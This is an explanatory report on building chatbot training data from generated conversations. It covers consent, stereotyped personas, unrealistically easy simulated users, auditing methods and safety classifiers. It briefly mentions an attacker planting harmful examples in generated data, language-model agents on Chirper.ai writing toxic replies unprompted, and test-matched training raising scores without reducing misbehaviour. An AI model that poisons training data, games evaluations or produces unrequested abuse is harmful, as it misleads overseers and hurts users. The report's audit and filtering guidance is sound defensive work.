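Kutasov and colleagues did not compare generated advice with human-written advice, so their results don't establish that generated advice is better. They also found that training on transcripts similar to the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Likewise, if a chatbot team generated conversations to match its own safety test, the score would rise whether or not the chatbot had become safer elsewhere.

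In a later, more pessimistic statement from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data may be an exception, but a developer cannot assume that its own generated conversations will be too, so it has to test the student in situations that the generator was never asked to write.

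Generating conversations on demand also appeals to developers working in languages with few recorded chats. PersonaFactory covers far more languages than any team could easily recruit speakers for. But a generator learns a language from human text, so it is likely to be weakest in the languages where developers most need it. Van Duijn and colleagues make the general point that a model's weaknesses also make it bad at generating examples that would correct them. Fluent speakers need to read the output before anyone trains a model on it.

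### One model speaking for everyone

The 810 people who wrote EmpatheticDialogues had different habits of speech and different prejudices, whereas a million conversations written by one generator all share that generator's habits. A student model trained on them can acquire what van Duijn and colleagues call a "caricatured version" of the generator's social biases. Later experiments on bias inheritance tested this.

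Wang and Singh (2023), in *Adding Guardrails to Advanced Chatbots*, warned that training other models on ChatGPT's text would spread its gender bias to them. They asked ChatGPT for ten short stories, ten poems and ten limericks about each of the larger American occupations, and compared the share that used female pronouns with the share of women in the job. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99. For example, women make up 87.9% of registered nurses, and nine of the ten stories about nurses used female pronouns.

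The match is closer than chance would usually produce. Women make up about 40% of both janitors and cooks, and all six sets of ten texts about these jobs had exactly four with female pronouns. If each text independently had a 40% chance of being about a woman, only about a quarter of sets would contain exactly four. The results need repeating before anyone relies on their precision. If they hold, ChatGPT reproduced the workforce's skew without increasing it.

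Developers can argue that a generator is easier to correct than crowdworkers. When Wang and Singh asked ChatGPT for gender-neutral texts, it always used "they". But a developer can only write such an instruction for a skew they already know about, and this instruction replaced one uniform pattern with another. Wang and Singh also ask what the right share of men and women would be. A developer has to choose a target, such as equal numbers or the proportions in the actual workforce, before calling the output biased.

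Unknown problems are hard to find in a large collection. At a minute each, reading the 990,000 generated chats in the earlier example would take 16,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would give a good estimate of how often a common fault occurs, but it could easily miss a rare one. If one chat in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, the collection has about 99 such chats, and there is a 90% chance that the sample has none. Van Duijn and colleagues note that an attacker who tampered with the generator could exploit this by planting a few harmful examples in a collection too large to audit.

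The same faults can then turn up in many products. If ten companies use one generator, a mistake it makes about asylum law may reach the customers of all ten. Using several generators helps, and van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. Human datasets can spread faults too. Many projects, including Synthetic-Persona-Chat and some of ConvoGen's experiments, started from Persona-Chat, so its oddities have spread widely.

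Even when a model writes accurate lines for a wheelchair user, no wheelchair user has had a chance to correct them or refuse to take part. In *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman similarly argued that synthetic data can give developers false confidence in a dataset's diversity and help them get round the need for consent. Their main example was generated faces for testing facial recognition, but the argument also applies to dialogue. A table listing 5,000 generated conversations with disabled speakers looks reassuring even if no disabled people contributed to them.

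Crowdsourced datasets have the same defect. In Persona-Chat, a healthy student playing an assigned character may have spoken for a disabled veteran. This is a fair criticism of Persona-Chat and a reason to record who wrote each conversation as well as who appears in it, but it does not make a generated speaker a substitute for a real one.

### Alternatives to full generation

Paying people for conversations is affordable when the developer needs thousands rather than millions. Banerjee and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.30 per example, so 10,000 examples would cost $13,000, though long conversations or expert speakers would cost more. The developer can also choose who takes part. For a chatbot that will serve deaf users, a few hundred conversations with deaf people may be more useful than a large set of generated conversations about them.

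Logs from people who have agreed to share them can be very good training data. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 45,000 of their logged conversations, all with replies from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, compared with 6.17 for Vicuna, which had trained on about eleven times as much text. A third model, trained on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's reply, scored 5.86, so the replies matter as well as the human questions.

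According to van Duijn and colleagues, most commercial providers forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models. So a developer has to check the licence of whichever model wrote the replies in a log or generated set.

Users' permission also matters. Zheng and colleagues obtained it through terms of use that every visitor had to accept. After the Luda decision, developers would be wise to ask for permission separately, state the purpose, and let people refuse without losing the service. Even then, users cannot consent for the friends or former partners they talk about.

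Human editing is slower but gives people some control over generated text. Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT accident details, a short story and a mood for the caller, and had it write a few turns at a time. A reviewer corrected each piece or asked for another version before the conversation continued. The reviewers edited 58% of the turns and deleted 20% of those ChatGPT generated. The 235 conversations took two months, partly because the researchers kept revising the instructions.

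The edited calls were still tidier than real ones. The researchers had asked for about 50 turns per generated call, and the edited calls averaged 46, while real calls averaged 197. Callers updated an earlier detail in 14.5% of the generated calls, compared with half of the real ones. Editors can remove errors they see, but they may not notice that something people often do is missing.

A developer can also start with the human data, measure what is missing and generate only that. This keeps the generated share low and gives reviewers less to read. The amount depends on how the developer defines the gap. Suppose a team has *N* human chats, *k* of which have some feature, such as a caller who corrects a mistake. If every generated chat has the feature, the number the team must add for a target share *t* is

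(*tN* − *k*) / (1 − *t*).

Suppose a team has 1,000 human chats, 200 of which contain a correction. If it wants half of all chats to contain one, it needs to add 600 generated chats with corrections, which would make up 37.5% of the enlarged set. If it decides instead that 300 examples are enough for the student to learn from, it needs to add only 100, or about 9%. A count is usually a more sensible target for a skill, because the student needs enough examples but doesn't need to see them at their natural frequency.

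### A procedure and two cases

A team can work through the decision in this order:

1. Collect the human conversations that people have clearly agreed to share, and count what is missing or what the current chatbot gets wrong.
2. For each gap, find out whether the people concerned could fill it, and at what cost.
3. If they cannot, generate a trial batch of about 200 conversations and have someone who knows the subject read all of them.
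4. If the trial is good, generate enough to fill the gap and keep the human data.
5. Train one student with the generated conversations and another without them, and compare the two on human conversations that neither has seen.

An insurer building a customer-service chatbot might have 5,000 chats from customers who agreed to their use, but only 40 that involve an injury. Waiting for more such chats would take years, and asking injured customers to relive an accident for a dataset would be unkind. The team could have a model draft injury-claim chats from a list its claims handlers have written, then have the handlers edit the drafts and add the corrections and confusion they hear every day. Adding 160 of these chats would bring the number involving an injury to 200, and the generated chats would make up about 3% of the training set.

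The team should not use generated conversations to fill every gap. If the logs contain few older customers because most of them telephone, generated conversations would only be guesses at how they would type. The insurer knows who these customers are and could invite some of them to try the chatbot, with their consent and for pay.

A companion chatbot is the harder case because the most relevant human data is intimate conversations and the users may be lonely or distressed. The team should begin with paid volunteers who know what they are contributing to, including people from groups that the chatbot might insult, as Luda insulted some. Generated small talk might make the companion more fluent, but the team would not learn from it how those people want to be spoken to.

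Generation is more useful for the companion's replies to users who threaten suicide or become abusive. The team cannot ask volunteers to have a crisis, and it needs good replies more than authentic ones. It could follow Kutasov and colleagues by having a model draft the replies and then rewrite them against a detailed written standard, which clinicians would write. Clinicians should then read every conversation, which is feasible for a few hundred. If the team cannot pay for that review, it should leave these conversations out of the training data and have the companion respond to any sign of a crisis with a fixed, clinician-approved message that includes a crisis line number.

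## Stereotypes and missing behaviour in simulated speakers

A persona specifies only some of a speaker's traits, such as being a 50-year-old nurse from Atlanta, and the generator has to supply the rest, from gender to typing style. The details it adds tend to make speakers from minority groups more stereotyped than real people, and chatbot users wordier, politer and easier to help than real users.

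### How a generator fills in a person

A language model favours common details over rare ones, which makes its speakers too typical. If 70% of a group have the typical value for each of five independent traits, only 17% (0.7 to the fifth power) are typical in all five. If a generator picks the typical value for each trait 90% of the time, 59% of its speakers are typical in all five. Each speaker is believable, but the share who are atypical in at least one trait falls from 83% to 41%.

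The model gives default values to traits that the persona leaves out. If no persona mentions a wheelchair or a first language other than English, few speakers are likely to have either. The developer's instructions can shift the defaults, as ConvoGen's list of suggested professions may have done.

Naming a speaker's group causes a different problem, because the generator may make the group the topic of the conversation. People seldom mention their ethnicity when they dispute a parking fine, for example, so text in which writers mention it is often about ethnicity. Some text about a group is also written by outsiders imagining what its members are like.

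In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe people from different groups, then looked for the words that set each group apart from a default group. The models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than human answers to the same prompts.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests four models in studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. It finds that the models misportray groups and also flatten them, making their members seem more alike than they are. The paper is about models that stand in for people in research, but a generator playing a persona does much the same thing.

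Stereotyped personas can score well on a quality check that measures only clarity and consistency. *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction. Participants found the generated ones clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more stereotypical and unrealistically positive.

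### A comparison with real self-descriptions

The most detailed comparison is *A Tale of Two Identities*, from Penn State University. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 141 people in the United States and kept 126 after removing answers that might have come from a chatbot. Each person answered six questions about themselves, their average day, their values and similar subjects.

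The researchers then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 play fictional people with matching backgrounds and answer the same questions. They used four versions of each persona. The shortest gave only the person's race, and the longest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 people, three models and four versions, this made 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

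The table lists some of the words that most distinguished each group, with the White group as the reference for the others. It also shows how much the answers within each group varied in meaning when the models were given only the person's race, with higher figures indicating more variety.

| Group | Models' words | People's words | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | midwest, hiking, town | husband, southern, son | 1.684 | 1.917 |
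| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz | analytical, career, tech | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots | technical, science, god | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Native American | ancestor, traditions, elders | learn, business, festival | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The real participants were bound to give more varied answers than these models, because they had different ages and jobs, while every persona in a group had the same one-word description. The differences between groups are more revealing, because the models were told equally little about each. The models' White personas were far more varied than their Asian or Native American ones, although the real groups were about equally varied.

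Models gave more varied answers when their personas included a full profile instead of race alone, but this closed only about a third of the gap with people. Across all groups, the variety of the models' answers rose from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910 for people.

The stereotypes were mostly flattering. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the generated answers for Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the real ones 0.48. A speaker who is proud of her roots and resilient in hardship gives a toxicity filter nothing to flag. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* gives the example of a 50-year-old African American woman whose generated answers covered gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but rarely all of them.

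The study is limited as evidence about dialogue. Each of the five groups in the table had only 21 to 28 real members. The questions also asked for self-descriptions, which invite more talk of identity than a request to return shoes does. The problem is therefore likely to be worse in social chat and companion data than in customer service.

The wording of the persona can reduce stereotyping. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examines two patterns, the theme of resilience in descriptions of Black people and the theme of heritage or culture in descriptions of non-White people generally. Both became less common when the prompt signalled the group through a name instead of a label, or when it used an interview format. However, a name identifies the group less exactly than a label does. If developers later replace the names at random, as in SODA, they should record the original personas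 so that others can check how the generator portrayed each group.

### What simulated users leave out

Stereotyping affects some simulated speakers more than others, but most simulated users are too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives a customer a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent has to meet it within company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 user simulators dealing with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

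The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulated customer, so it failed about two-fifths less often with that simulator. Most of the general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did.

The conversations differed in ways that help to explain the gap:

| Share of customer turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
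| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, whereas a person might give a first name and wait to be asked for the rest. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators politely tried another way. GPT-4o also hedged twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear.

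The people in this study were paid to play a part, and a real stranded passenger might behave differently. But a comparison with real chats gave similar results. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting averaged between 309 and 2,102. These six also gave more positive feedback and included more personal details than real users did.

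Detailed personas made some of these problems worse. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation with the description "a human user" and 2,102 with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The kinds of personal information it revealed also differed more from those in the real chats, and the same happened with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. The simulators seem to recite the persona, much as the Penn State personas kept bringing up their race.

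Liu, Yun and colleagues also measured vocabulary diversity with MTLD, on which ConvoGen's conversations scored highly. Real users scored 59 and the prompted simulators scored between 112 and 153, so a higher score in this setting indicates a less realistic user.

The real conversations came from the part of WildChat that excludes toxic ones, so a comparison with unfiltered logs would probably have shown an even larger difference in rudeness.

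An earlier study, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users, all planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill with an assistant's help. People more often built up a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in politeness, formality, feedback and awareness of the assistant's false statements. But the conditions were not quite equal, since the people had 79 tasks and several brands of assistant, while the simulated users had 22 tasks and only GPT models.

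In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) defined ten kinds of disorder in human conversation, including interruptions, misunderstandings, evasive answers and self-contradiction. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 the first part of a real meeting or debate and had them write the next 30 turns. When simply asked for human-like conversation, the models produced far fewer of these behaviours than the people had.

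The finding is better supported for interruptions than for contradictions. In a check of 1,080 turns, human annotators marked about 33 interruptions but only about six contradictions, and they often disagreed about the contradictions. Simulated speakers may well contradict themselves less than people do, but this material contains too few contradictions to estimate the difference.

### Why an easy user is a bias in training data

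An assistant learns to reply to conversations like those in its training data. If every simulated customer gives an order number, an email address and a date in the first message, the correct response is nearly always to act on them, so the assistant gets few examples of asking for a missing detail. If customers accept every mistake cheerfully, it also gets few examples of calming an upset customer. A social chatbot trained on the simulated users' messages may become as wordy and agreeable as they are.

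As in the nurse example, generated data can easily outweigh the pattern in the human data. If 29% of user turns are short in the human data and 1% in the generated data, an equal mix has 15%, provided the conversations have similar numbers of turns. At the same rates, the team that expanded ten thousand chats to a million would have 1.3% short turns.

This is a bias in the sense of a systematic difference in service. The student was trained on long, clear and courteous messages, so it may serve people who write differently less well, such as those writing in a second language, those who do not know the technical term for their problem, and those in distress. A developer could balance the personas perfectly by age, race and gender and still have this problem if every persona writes in the same clear, patient style.

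None of these studies trained a student on simulated users and then measured how well it served different groups, so the harm to the student is an inference. The student's pretraining may already have exposed it to some of the missing behaviour. Generated user turns can also be useful despite their faults, since Graf and colleagues found gains in long conversations.

### Choosing who speaks

Developers have several ways to get more realistic speakers, and each corrects a different fault.

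**Population statistics** correct the mix of people who appear in the simulated conversations. A developer can draw each persona's age, job, region and disability from census tables instead of letting the generator choose them. Drawing these traits together, rather than separately, preserves the real connections between them and helps avoid personas such as a 19-year-old judge. But census tables don't show how people talk, and the generator can still turn an accurate label into a caricature. It is safer to give the generator only the traits that matter to the conversation. For example, a prompt about a late parcel doesn't need to include the customer's ethnicity.

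**Seeds from real conversations** add behaviour that statistics don't record, such as giving half the facts or changing one's mind. It is best to keep the users' own messages, where consent and privacy allow, and generate only the replies. Rewriting the messages loses some of the benefit, as when PersonaFactory's rewriting narrowed the range of styles in real WildChat logs. Real seeds also reproduce the mix of people who wrote them, so a log from young programmers will produce more simulated speakers who are young programmers.

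**Using several generators** dilutes the habits of any one model, such as overusing a phrase or an occupation, but does less about faults that models share. The three models in the Penn State study all overused racial markers, although they came from three different companies. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better simulators, so switching to one is not a dependable solution either.

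**A simulator tuned on real customers** can reproduce their style most closely. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with at most about a billion parameters, on 87,677 technical-support chats between a telecommunications company's customers and its human staff. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations and chose the more realistic. The researchers converted the 333 votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Real conversations scored 1111, those from the best tuned model 1103 and those from GPT-4o-mini 845. On the usual Elo scale, volunteers would choose a real conversation over one from the tuned model about 51% of the time, and over one from GPT-4o-mini about 82% of the time.

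Tuned simulators seem most trustworthy on the kind of conversation they learned from. UserLM, trained on WildChat users, came closest to real users overall in tests by Liu, Yun and colleagues, whose real sample also came partly from WildChat. It did worse on the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, scoring 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while the best prompted model scored 76.0 and people compared with one another scored 92.7. The agent also succeeded less often with the tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following a complicated role, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

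A company with 87,677 real chats could also train the student on them directly. The simulator is more useful for situations missing from the logs, such as questions about a new product, but it does not remove the privacy problem.

Asking a model to behave more like a person takes less work but is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Kamoi and colleagues listed the ten disorderly behaviours and asked for them at a natural rate, the models produced too many. Models trained on human conversations overused a few behaviours, such as repetition.

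Having a model check and correct each simulated turn can help with obvious defects. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), people preferred the corrected turn in 63.3% of 120 pairs. But one of the checks penalises simulated users who repeat themselves or fail to move the conversation on, and real users do both. A developer who wants realistic users should correct false statements and confused roles, but keep normal human lapses such as repetition.

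For most teams, the best starting point is real messages, used with consent and paired with generated replies. Teams can then use population statistics to see who is missing from the data. A tuned simulator is worth considering only when the team has many real conversations of the right kind.

### Auditing the text before training

An audit compares the generated conversations with human ones from a similar setting. Teams should do this before training, while they can still change the personas or prompts and regenerate the data.

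The simplest check is to count how often each trait and role appears. For each conversation, a reviewer or a model records the speakers' jobs, genders and other stated traits, and who gives and receives help. "Not stated" should be a separate category, because guessing would add the reviewer's biases to the generator's. If a model does the labelling, people should check a sample from every group.

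Small differences take a lot of data to detect. Suppose that women are 70% of the nurses in the human conversations and 75% of those in the generated ones. The number of conversations needed from each dataset is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.70 and 0.75, *n* is about 1,250. A jump from 70% to 90% would take only about 60.

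Each of those conversations has to include a nurse. If one chat in 200 does, the team needs 250,000 chats from each source to find 1,250 that include one. A set of 10,000 human chats would contain only about 50, which is enough to detect a gap no smaller than roughly 15 to 20 points. The team could combine nurses with carers, nannies and similar jobs, as long as it chooses the grouping before looking at the results. Conversations from the same worker or the same seed also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

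A team can find stereotypes it did not anticipate by comparing the words in conversations with speakers from different groups. Suppose "resilience" occurs 120 times in 100,000 words by Black speakers and 40 times in 100,000 words by White speakers. The odds of the word are about three times as high for the Black speakers, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. The standard error of this log odds ratio is the square root of 1/120 + 1/40, or about 0.18. Dividing 1.10 by 0.18 gives about 6, well above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

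Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a version of this test that also accounts for each word's overall frequency, which makes the results for rare words more stable. Even so, a team that tests 10,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 500 false findings if there are no real differences. The team should run the same test on the human data and read the flagged words in context, since a nurse who mentions resilience after a night shift, for example, isn't a stereotype.

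*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few projects to have compared the associations in generated text with those in its source. The researchers generated a huge set of text in ten Indian languages for pretraining. It isn't dialogue, but the method would work on a large dialogue collection. They trained word vectors, lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together, and measured whether words linked to Islam, such as "mosque", were closer to words such as "extremist" than words linked to Hinduism, such as "temple", were. The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average associations, in standard deviations, and the researchers treat values above about 1 as strong stereotyping.

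| Association in Hindi text | Source web pages | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Islam with negative words, compared with Hinduism | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Marginalised castes with unpleasant words, compared with upper castes | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| Dark skin with negative words, compared with fair skin | 1.46 | 1.29 |

Here the generated text was less biased than its source on all three measures, which is evidence that generation does not always make bias worse. The reduction for caste looks the most reliable, since another sample of generated textbook-style text scored a similar 0.73. The reductions for religion and skin colour are less certain, because further samples of generated textbooks scored 1.30 and 1.34 for religion, and one scored 1.46 for skin colour, the same as the source pages. Both stereotypes remained strong in any case.

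The results also varied with the kind of text. The effect size for religion was 0.67 in articles written from a persona's point of view and 1.73 in how-to guides, and gender stereotypes were strongest in stories. A good result on textbooks therefore cannot replace a test of the dialogue.

Manoj and colleagues tried to reduce the religious bias by replacing about 20 biased passages for each target word with passages that reversed the stereotype. The effect size fell only from 1.34 to 1.29. Reversing the stereotype is also questionable because it associates Hindus with negative words instead. Adding ordinary, neutral scenes with both groups would be better.

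**Swapping names and pronouns.** A swap test can show whether a group label changes what the generator writes. A team takes 200 seeds, writes two versions of each that differ only in the speaker's name and pronouns, and generates a conversation from each version. Suppose that in 30 pairs the speaker is the boss only in the male version, and in 10 pairs only in the female version. The difference of 20, divided by the square root of 40, is about 3.2, which is too large to attribute to chance. The test needs no human data, so it suits teams with few human chats. A generator's output also varies from run to run, so the team should generate twice from some unchanged seeds to see how much the text differs without a swap.

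Swapping names in finished conversations can show whether a labelling model judges the same words differently when the speaker is called Jamal or Greg, but not what the generator would have written for the other name.

A team can also train a classifier to tell real conversations from generated ones, using equal numbers of each and testing it on conversations it has not seen. An accuracy near 50% means it cannot tell them apart. When Veyret and colleagues did this with whole conversations, the classifier was right 97.7% of the time for their best tuned model and every time for GPT-4o-mini. Translating the conversations into polite English first made little difference, so the classifier was not relying only on typing errors.

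The classifier's score alone is a poor guide to how realistic people find a conversation. The volunteers could hardly tell the tuned model's conversations from real ones, although the classifier almost always could. A small version of Gemma was the hardest model to detect from single customer turns, with 63.6% accuracy, but people rated its whole conversations among the least realistic. The classifier is more useful for finding out what is wrong with generated text, since a simple version that counts words and phrases can list those that most give it away. If it detects generated speakers from one group more easily than those from another, the team should check the more easily detected group for stereotypes. Real and generated chats must have the same format and subjects, or the classifier may learn only how each file marks the speakers' names.

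Simulated speakers that matched human speakers perfectly would still produce biased data, because human conversations are biased too. The team has to decide which human patterns to keep, such as short messages, and which to leave out, such as insults.

Many teams use a language model to score generated conversations for quality, but such judges may give the simulated style higher scores. When Veyret and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, it gave the customers it had simulated 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52, although the volunteers had rated those simulated conversations the least realistic. Filtering by such a score would discard real conversations and keep the artificial ones.

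Kamoi and colleagues also found that rating whole conversations for consistency and collaboration missed gaps in behaviour that appeared when a model checked each turn for particular behaviours. The model's results need checking too, because in their 1,080-turn test it found 12 interruptions where people found about 33, and 42 unclear statements where people found about 10.

The audit should therefore include human readers, some of them from the groups portrayed. Showing them 20 or 30 conversations with the same kind of speaker side by side helps, because a grandmother who cooks and prays stands out as a stereotype only when the other grandmothers do the same.

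## Filtering harmful and explicit content

Besides stereotypes, some generated conversations contain insults, threats and sexual material that nobody asked for. Filtering can remove most of this before training, but every filter misses some harmful conversations, discards some good ones, and makes more mistakes with some groups' speech than with others'.

### How harmful turns arise without a request

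Some harmful text comes from the seed conversations. If a team gives the generator a scraped chat that contains a slur and asks for ten similar chats, some of the ten will probably contain slurs too. Abusive requests in the seeds can also remain after rewording, as in PersonaFactory.

Role-play is another source of explicit or abusive language. A persona such as "a flirtatious barmaid" or "a retired soldier with a short temper" doesn't mention such language, but a generator that plays the part convincingly may produce it. Some generators are more prone to this than others. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safety classifier that needed unsafe replies as training examples. The team generated them with a base model, which has had no fine-tuning, because fine-tuned chat models rarely write such replies.

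A single rude line can also make the rest of a generated conversation rude, because the model writes each turn as a continuation of the earlier ones, and in human text one insult often follows another.

In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) looked for this effect on Chirper.ai, a social network whose members are all language-model agents. A person writes a description of each agent, and the agent then posts and comments on its own. They collected 10.4 million posts and comments from about 75,000 agents, scored the English ones with a toxicity classifier and counted the highest-scoring 10% as toxic.

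Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts. Agents were also more likely to have written a toxic comment after replying to toxic posts than after replying to the same number of harmless ones. A simple classifier given the number of toxic posts an agent had replied to could predict with 87% accuracy whether the agent had ever written a toxic comment. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time.

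The researchers also found that the chance of a toxic comment rises with the number of posts an agent has answered, but this is weak evidence that exposure changes agents. If every comment had a fixed 2% chance of being toxic, 64% of agents would have written at least one after 50 comments. The comparison of toxic with harmless posts is more informative, though an agent with a sexual persona may simply choose sexual posts to comment on. Most of the text also came from older models. GPT-3.5 wrote about a third of it and GPT-4 only 0.3%.

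Coppolillo and colleagues had another model read the descriptions of agents that had made toxic replies to both toxic and harmless posts. About 68% of these agents had no instruction to be toxic. Among the descriptions that did call for toxic content, 61% were sexual and 23% hateful. Screening descriptions is therefore worthwhile, but on its own it is likely to miss most of the agents that write toxic replies.

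### A filtering procedure

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that the slowest checks have the least text to cover.

1. Write down what counts as harmful for this chatbot, with examples.
2. Apply that policy to the seeds and personas before generating anything.
3. Tell the generator how speakers should respond to rudeness, sexual advances and talk of self-harm.
4. Use word rules to mark conversations for a closer look.
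5. Run a trained classifier on every conversation.
6. Send the uncertain cases to a language model that judges them against the written policy.
7. Have people read a sample of what the filters kept and of what they removed.

Writing the policy on what to filter takes the most thought. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation tool. The researchers divided each category of content into levels. For hate, the most serious level covers threats and calls for violence against a group, and the next covers derogatory stereotypes. The lowest level is acceptable and covers neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. Sex education is also acceptable, but erotic text is not. The researchers met regularly with the people labelling the data to discuss borderline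 cases, then clarified the instructions.

A policy for dialogue also has to distinguish between speakers. For example, it should prohibit an assistant from encouraging a user to die without treating the user's statement that they want to die as a violation.

Instructions to the generator work best when they describe the response the team wants. For example, the team can specify that when one speaker insults the other, the insulted speaker calmly sets a limit and does not return the insult. "Never be rude" is a worse instruction because it would remove the rude users that a chatbot needs to learn to handle. The team can also stop generating a conversation as soon as a reply fails the classifier, before later turns build on it.

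Filtering with word lists is fast but crude. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list of offensive words on short English statements designed to be difficult. Some were hateful but contained no slur or swear word. Others were harmless but resembled hate, such as objections that quoted an insult. The list flagged 52.7% of the harmless statements and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. Conversations containing a listed word are therefore worth checking, but the word alone is rarely a good enough reason to delete them.

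For the sixth step, a team can use a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that labels text according to a written policy it is given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle harms and for developers who have too few labelled examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version has an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation test and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot.

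In a harder test, the model had to label each text under several policies at once, and it got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. Its accuracy on each individual policy may have been much higher. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI also warns that the policy-reading model is slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. In its own systems, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the text that a similar model then examines.

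### How safety classifiers read a conversation

Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard receives a policy, a list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply. It outputs a label and a category such as violence or self-harm. For a reply, the output also indicates whether the assistant refused the request.

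The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, from the Qwen Team's tests on English text. Each score is an average over seven sets of examples.

| Guard model | User messages | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 86.2 | 83.6 |

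Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies allow and others forbid. Controversial text counts as unsafe in the table's averages. The Qwen Team reports higher figures for the large version, 90.0 and 83.9, because it counted controversial text as either safe or unsafe on each test, depending on which scored better. A developer who uses one policy can't make that choice for each test. The smallest version scores within about two points of the largest, which makes it attractive for checking a million chats.

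The "controversial" label shows how much a classifier's score depends on the labelling policy. On ToxicChat, the large version scores 82.8 if controversial messages count as safe and 68.9 if they count as unsafe. On Aegis, another test, it scores 76.0 and 91.4 respectively. The better setting differs because the people who labelled ToxicChat were more permissive than those who labelled Aegis. A developer should therefore choose a classifier by testing it on a few hundred conversations labelled under the developer's own policy.

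The same labelled conversations can also help set the threshold, the score above which a filter removes a conversation. When a classifier is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that for every open guard model they tested, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points on average on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as the log of a software agent. A threshold that works on single messages may therefore be badly wrong for long generated dialogues.

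### Harm that builds over several turns

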